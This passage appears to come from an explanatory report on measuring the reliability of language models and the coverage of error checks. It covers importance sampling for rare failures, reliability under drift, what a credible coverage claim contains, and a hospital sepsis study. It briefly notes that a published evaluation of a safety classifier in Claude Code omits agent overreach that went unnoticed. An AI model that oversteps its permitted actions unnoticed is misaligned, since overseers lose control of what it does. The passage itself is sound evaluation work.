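Audits become impractical when failures are very rare but serious. By the clean-audit formula, certifying a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean audits. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring such a rate with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million samples. The paper's alternative method depends on failures being concentrated in a few kinds of input.

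Researchers wrote nine templates for school mathematics problems, generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, and gave them to three small models. The failures clustered. For example, in a template about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

The method first samples all versions evenly. It then samples more often from the names and numbers that appeared in failures, and repeats this for ten rounds. A fixed share of the sampling stays even, so every version can still be drawn. Finally, the method weights each failure to correct for the oversampling, just as the insurer reweighted its refusal letters.

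The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template when the majority of 16 attempts decided the answer. With four attempts, the method saved almost nothing on that template because random slips hid the pattern. For every other pairing of model and template, the saving ranged from nothing to about 17-fold. Even these smaller savings can make a test practical. On one template, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

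An insurer could generate test claims in a similar way, varying the cause of damage, the number of deductibles and the type of policy, and have code calculate the correct payment. The method is less useful for judgements that code can't check, or for a model whose failures are spread evenly. The researchers have not yet tried it on large models.

The result is also a failure rate for the generated claims, and customers may send a different mix. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of reliability from software engineering, which is the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure, given a stated mix of uses. In the earlier drift example, a storm raised the insurer's error rate from 2% to 3.5%. The chance of 20 correct letters in a row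 would then fall from 0.98²⁰, or 67%, to 0.965²⁰, or 49%, although the model hasn't changed.

The calculation assumes that each task is independent, as when every letter starts in a new session. That assumption doesn't hold for an agent that carries memory between steps, because one early mistake can cause several later ones. For agents, the insurer would do better to count whole claims as successes or failures than to multiply the success rates of individual steps.

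### What a credible coverage claim contains

A supplier that says its check "catches 95% of errors" has left out most of what a buyer needs to know. A credible claim should state:

- what counts as an error, with separate results for the serious kinds and for omissions
- which outputs and dates it covers, and which versions of the model, the prompt and the checks were running
- how many outputs the check examined, and how the organisation chose the audit sample and weighted it
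- who judged the sample, whether they knew the check's verdict, how often they agreed and who settled their differences
- how many errors the check flagged and how many the audit found among unflagged outputs, with a 95% interval for coverage
- the false-alarm rate and the stop rate
- which errors surfaced later, and how long the organisation waited for them.

Using the weighted audit above, the insurer could report that its check flagged 40% of wrong letters over ten working days (95% interval 35–47%), along with the other details. The 40% figure sounds far less impressive than 95%, but a buyer could use it to calculate an escape rate. Poursoltan and colleagues add that data from routine use may be enough for local improvements, but claims about reliability in high-stakes work may need independent judges or data collected for the purpose.

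Some published figures from deployed systems come close to measuring how many errors go uncaught. Anthropic's test of the classifier in Claude Code gives both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate on real actions, but it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

The San Diego hospitals later used a newer version of their sepsis system in a trial with 66 emergency physicians. Routine reporting covers only 20 cases a month across the health system, about four months after discharge, but the newer version assessed every eligible emergency patient at discharge. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts reviewed all 301 cases to which the standard applied and agreed with the system on 92%.

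Reviewing every case is stronger than reviewing a sample, but the 92% figure measures agreement with the experts rather than coverage. If most patients received the right care, the system could agree with the experts 92% of the time and still miss many of the cases where care fell short. Coverage would be the share of the failures identified by the experts that the system also marked as failures. The researchers also improved the system during the trial, so the 92% doesn't describe a single version.
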